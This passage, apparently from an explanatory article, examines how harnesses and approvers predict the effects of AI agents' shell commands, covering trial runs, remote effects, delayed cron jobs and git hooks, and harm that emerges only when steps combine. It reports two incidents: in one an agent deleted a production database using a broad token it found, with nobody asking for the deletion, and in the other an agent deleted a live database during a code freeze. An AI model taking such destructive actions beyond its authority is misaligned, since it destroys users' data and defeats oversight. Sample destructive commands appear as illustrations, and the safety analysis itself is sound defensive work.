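The shell starts both copies at once, and `out.txt` usually ends up with the contents of whichever finishes last. hS treats such a group as one unit and doesn't check for conflicts inside it, so it records only the outcome that occurred.

Processes can also share files that don't appear in their commands. When Liargkovas and colleagues first ran a bioinformatics program under hS, it ran slightly slower than normal, even though its steps looked independent. hS's records showed that all its Java processes were writing performance data to the same place, `/tmp/hsperfdata`. After the researchers turned this logging off, hS ran the program 1.75 times as fast as normal.

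Programs often use lock files to prevent conflicts, but these locks can fail during a trial run. The package manager apt, for example, uses a lock so that two installations don't change the system at once. In an overlay, the lock would be on a private copy, so an installation outside the overlay wouldn't detect it. Liargkovas and colleagues list lock files, shared caches and databases among the cases that hS can't handle safely. They say programs that use these may need their own rules for locking or merging changes.

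### A production database deleted with one request

A command can also change data on a computer that the harness doesn't control. In April 2026, an agent deleted the database that the company PocketOS used for its live service. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports the account of the founder, Jer Crane, who said the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6.

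The hosting company, Railway, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It includes the command but does not name the customer. The command used `curl`, a program for sending web requests, to send Railway a `volumeDelete` instruction with the identifier of a storage volume.

The agent had found an access token on the user's machine. The token covered the customer's entire Railway account, although Railway also offers tokens for single projects. According to Abdelwahab, nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It had decided that this was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

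Tom's Hardware first reported that the backups were gone too. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that the company recovered all the data. Railway has an interest in how people see the incident, but Tom's Hardware also later reported the recovery.

The methods would have told an approver different things about this command:

| Method | What it would probably have shown |
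|---|---|
| Reading the text | a request to delete a volume, but not what the volume contained |
| Symbolic execution | nothing, without a specification of Railway's service |
| Dry run | nothing, because `curl` can't simulate what a server will do |
| Trial run with network access | few or no file changes, after the real database had gone |
| Trial run without network access | a failed attempt to contact Railway |
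| Language model's forecast | a deleted volume, but production data only if the prompt said so |

For this command, the text was more informative than a trial run. Wu and colleagues found the opposite when the damage was hidden inside tools. But the text didn't show whether anyone could undo the deletion. A user who deleted the same volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion requested through the API took effect immediately.

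Railway then removed this difference by making deletions through the programming interface wait 48 hours too, according to its *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). A wrong prediction will now do much less harm, although the command is no easier to predict.

### Holding back remote effects

Cutting off the network prevents remote damage during a trial, but can also hide local damage. This command uploads an archive and then deletes the local copy:

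`curl -fT photos.zip https://backup.example/ && rm photos.zip`

Without a network, `curl` fails, so `rm` never runs and the trial shows no deletion. With a network, the archive disappears from the machine.

Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a recording proxy, a program that stands in for the remote server, records each request and returns a placeholder reply. If the placeholder indicates success, the trial will show `photos.zip` being deleted. This would be a false alarm if the real server then rejected the upload. A program that needs real data from the server may also behave quite differently when it receives a placeholder.

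Downloads are easier to handle. Wu and colleagues point out that a harness can let a command fetch packages from approved servers, because the files arrive in the container and a rollback removes them.

Another approach lets the command run but delays anything visible to the outside world. *Cordon* (2026), a design for agents' transactions, separates local changes, which the system can restore, from external effects such as messages, network requests and updates to an issue tracker. Before releasing an external effect, the system must check whether the agent is authorized to cause it and whether its data came from a legitimate source. A delay suits an email better than a database query, since the agent may need the query's answer before it can continue.

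If the effect has already happened, the remaining option is compensation, a second action that offsets the first, such as refunding a payment. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews several systems that do this and concludes that a local transaction or a log of past actions is not enough by itself. The systems also depend on guarantees, for example that repeating a request has no further effect, or that the developer has supplied a way to reverse it. The Agent libOS system records what kind of rollback is possible but doesn't carry out the compensation, which needs its own authorisation.

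Some effects have no adequate compensation. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) does not count a restored local file as proof that a disclosure has been reversed. If a password leaks, for example, the user still has to change it.

*Can You Undo It?* proposes that tools include a statement of how reversible each action is. Tools that use the Model Context Protocol can already carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", but those labels don't directly show how to reverse the effect, who may do so, what it costs or how long it remains possible. In the PocketOS case, an approver would have needed to know how long the deletion could be reversed. According to the protocol, labels from an untrusted source also shouldn't be trusted.

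Rolling back an agent can cause new remote effects. If an agent makes a payment and the harness then restores an earlier checkpoint, the agent loses its record of the payment and may make it again. The ACRFence system keeps a separate record of irreversible effects to restrict such retries. Few systems seem to go this far. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined, about 6%, had any rollback mechanism.

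### Commands that act later

Some commands do little when they run but arrange for something else to happen later. This one schedules a deletion for three o'clock every morning:

`echo '0 3 * * * rm -rf /home/ana/exports/*' | crontab -`

The command that schedules the nightly deletions in `exports` immediately replaces the user's table of scheduled jobs, including any jobs already in it. A forecast that lists only this change has a precision and recall of 1 for the command itself. But a different process will carry out the deletions, removing whatever is in `exports` at the time, and the harness won't be there to stop it.

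A Git hook works in a similar way. If a command creates the file `.git/hooks/pre-commit`, Git will run that file before each later commit. Lamprou and colleagues tested harmful hooks of this kind. A trial run of the command that installs the hook would show only one new file. A trial run of a later `git commit` could show what the hook changes, but a user who commits by hand probably won't do one first.

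The published remedy is to judge a delayed action when the agent sets it up. Wu and colleagues instruct CAPER's approver to look for anything that a command causes to run at a later installation, build, commit or startup. CAPER's report can help by including the text of a small new hook. But the approver then has to predict what the hook will do from its text, which is as difficult as predicting what a command will do, and the hook will run in a future state that nobody can inspect yet.

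### Safe steps that add up to harm

Two commands that are each safe alone can do harm together. Suppose a user has a directory called `photos` and a full copy called `photos-backup`, and an agent short of disk space proposes to delete both, in separate commands. An approver tests each command against the live files and finds that deleting `photos` would leave the backup, and that deleting `photos-backup` would leave the originals. If the approver therefore allows both, the user loses every photo.

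Testing the second command on top of the first one's changes, as `try` allows, would reveal the problem because `photos` would already be missing. Lamprou and colleagues report that several students ran a whole agent session inside `try` and inspected all the file changes before committing any, which shows the combined result of many commands.

Information can leak in small steps too. An agent might read a configuration file that contains a password, write a summary of it, and post the summary to a public issue tracker. Reading the file changes nothing, writing the summary only creates a local file, and posting a summary is routine. *Cordon* treats summaries, temporary files and encoded data as derived from the agent's earlier actions, so the system can consider where they came from before it releases the post.

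### Whether the user wanted the effect

Even a complete and correct list of effects, including remote and later ones, doesn't show which effects the user wanted. In one of Wu and colleagues' test cases, for example, the user asks the agent to run a database migration, which changes a database's structure, with `make migrate`. In CAPER's trial run, the database shrinks from 32 KB to 20 KB because the command also deletes three tables. The approver blocks the command because data would be lost without a backup. The agent then makes a backup and runs only the migration script, which leaves the tables in place.

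The approver was right, because the test's designers had added the deletion as hidden damage. But a migration meant to remove three obsolete tables would have shrunk the database in the same way. The approver could not have used the effects report or the request, which didn't mention tables, to tell the two cases apart.

Sometimes the missing information is an instruction. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives, according to social media posts by the agent's user, Jason Lemkin, reported in Fortune (2025). The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems. A forecast could have listed the deletion, but an approver would also have needed to know about the freeze to see that the deletion was forbidden.

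If the user's request is ambiguous, the approver has to guess or ask. Asking is safer, but Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless, but it does mean that a harmful request appears among many that should be approved. A delay like Railway's 48 hours gives a user who approved a harmful request time to notice that something is missing.
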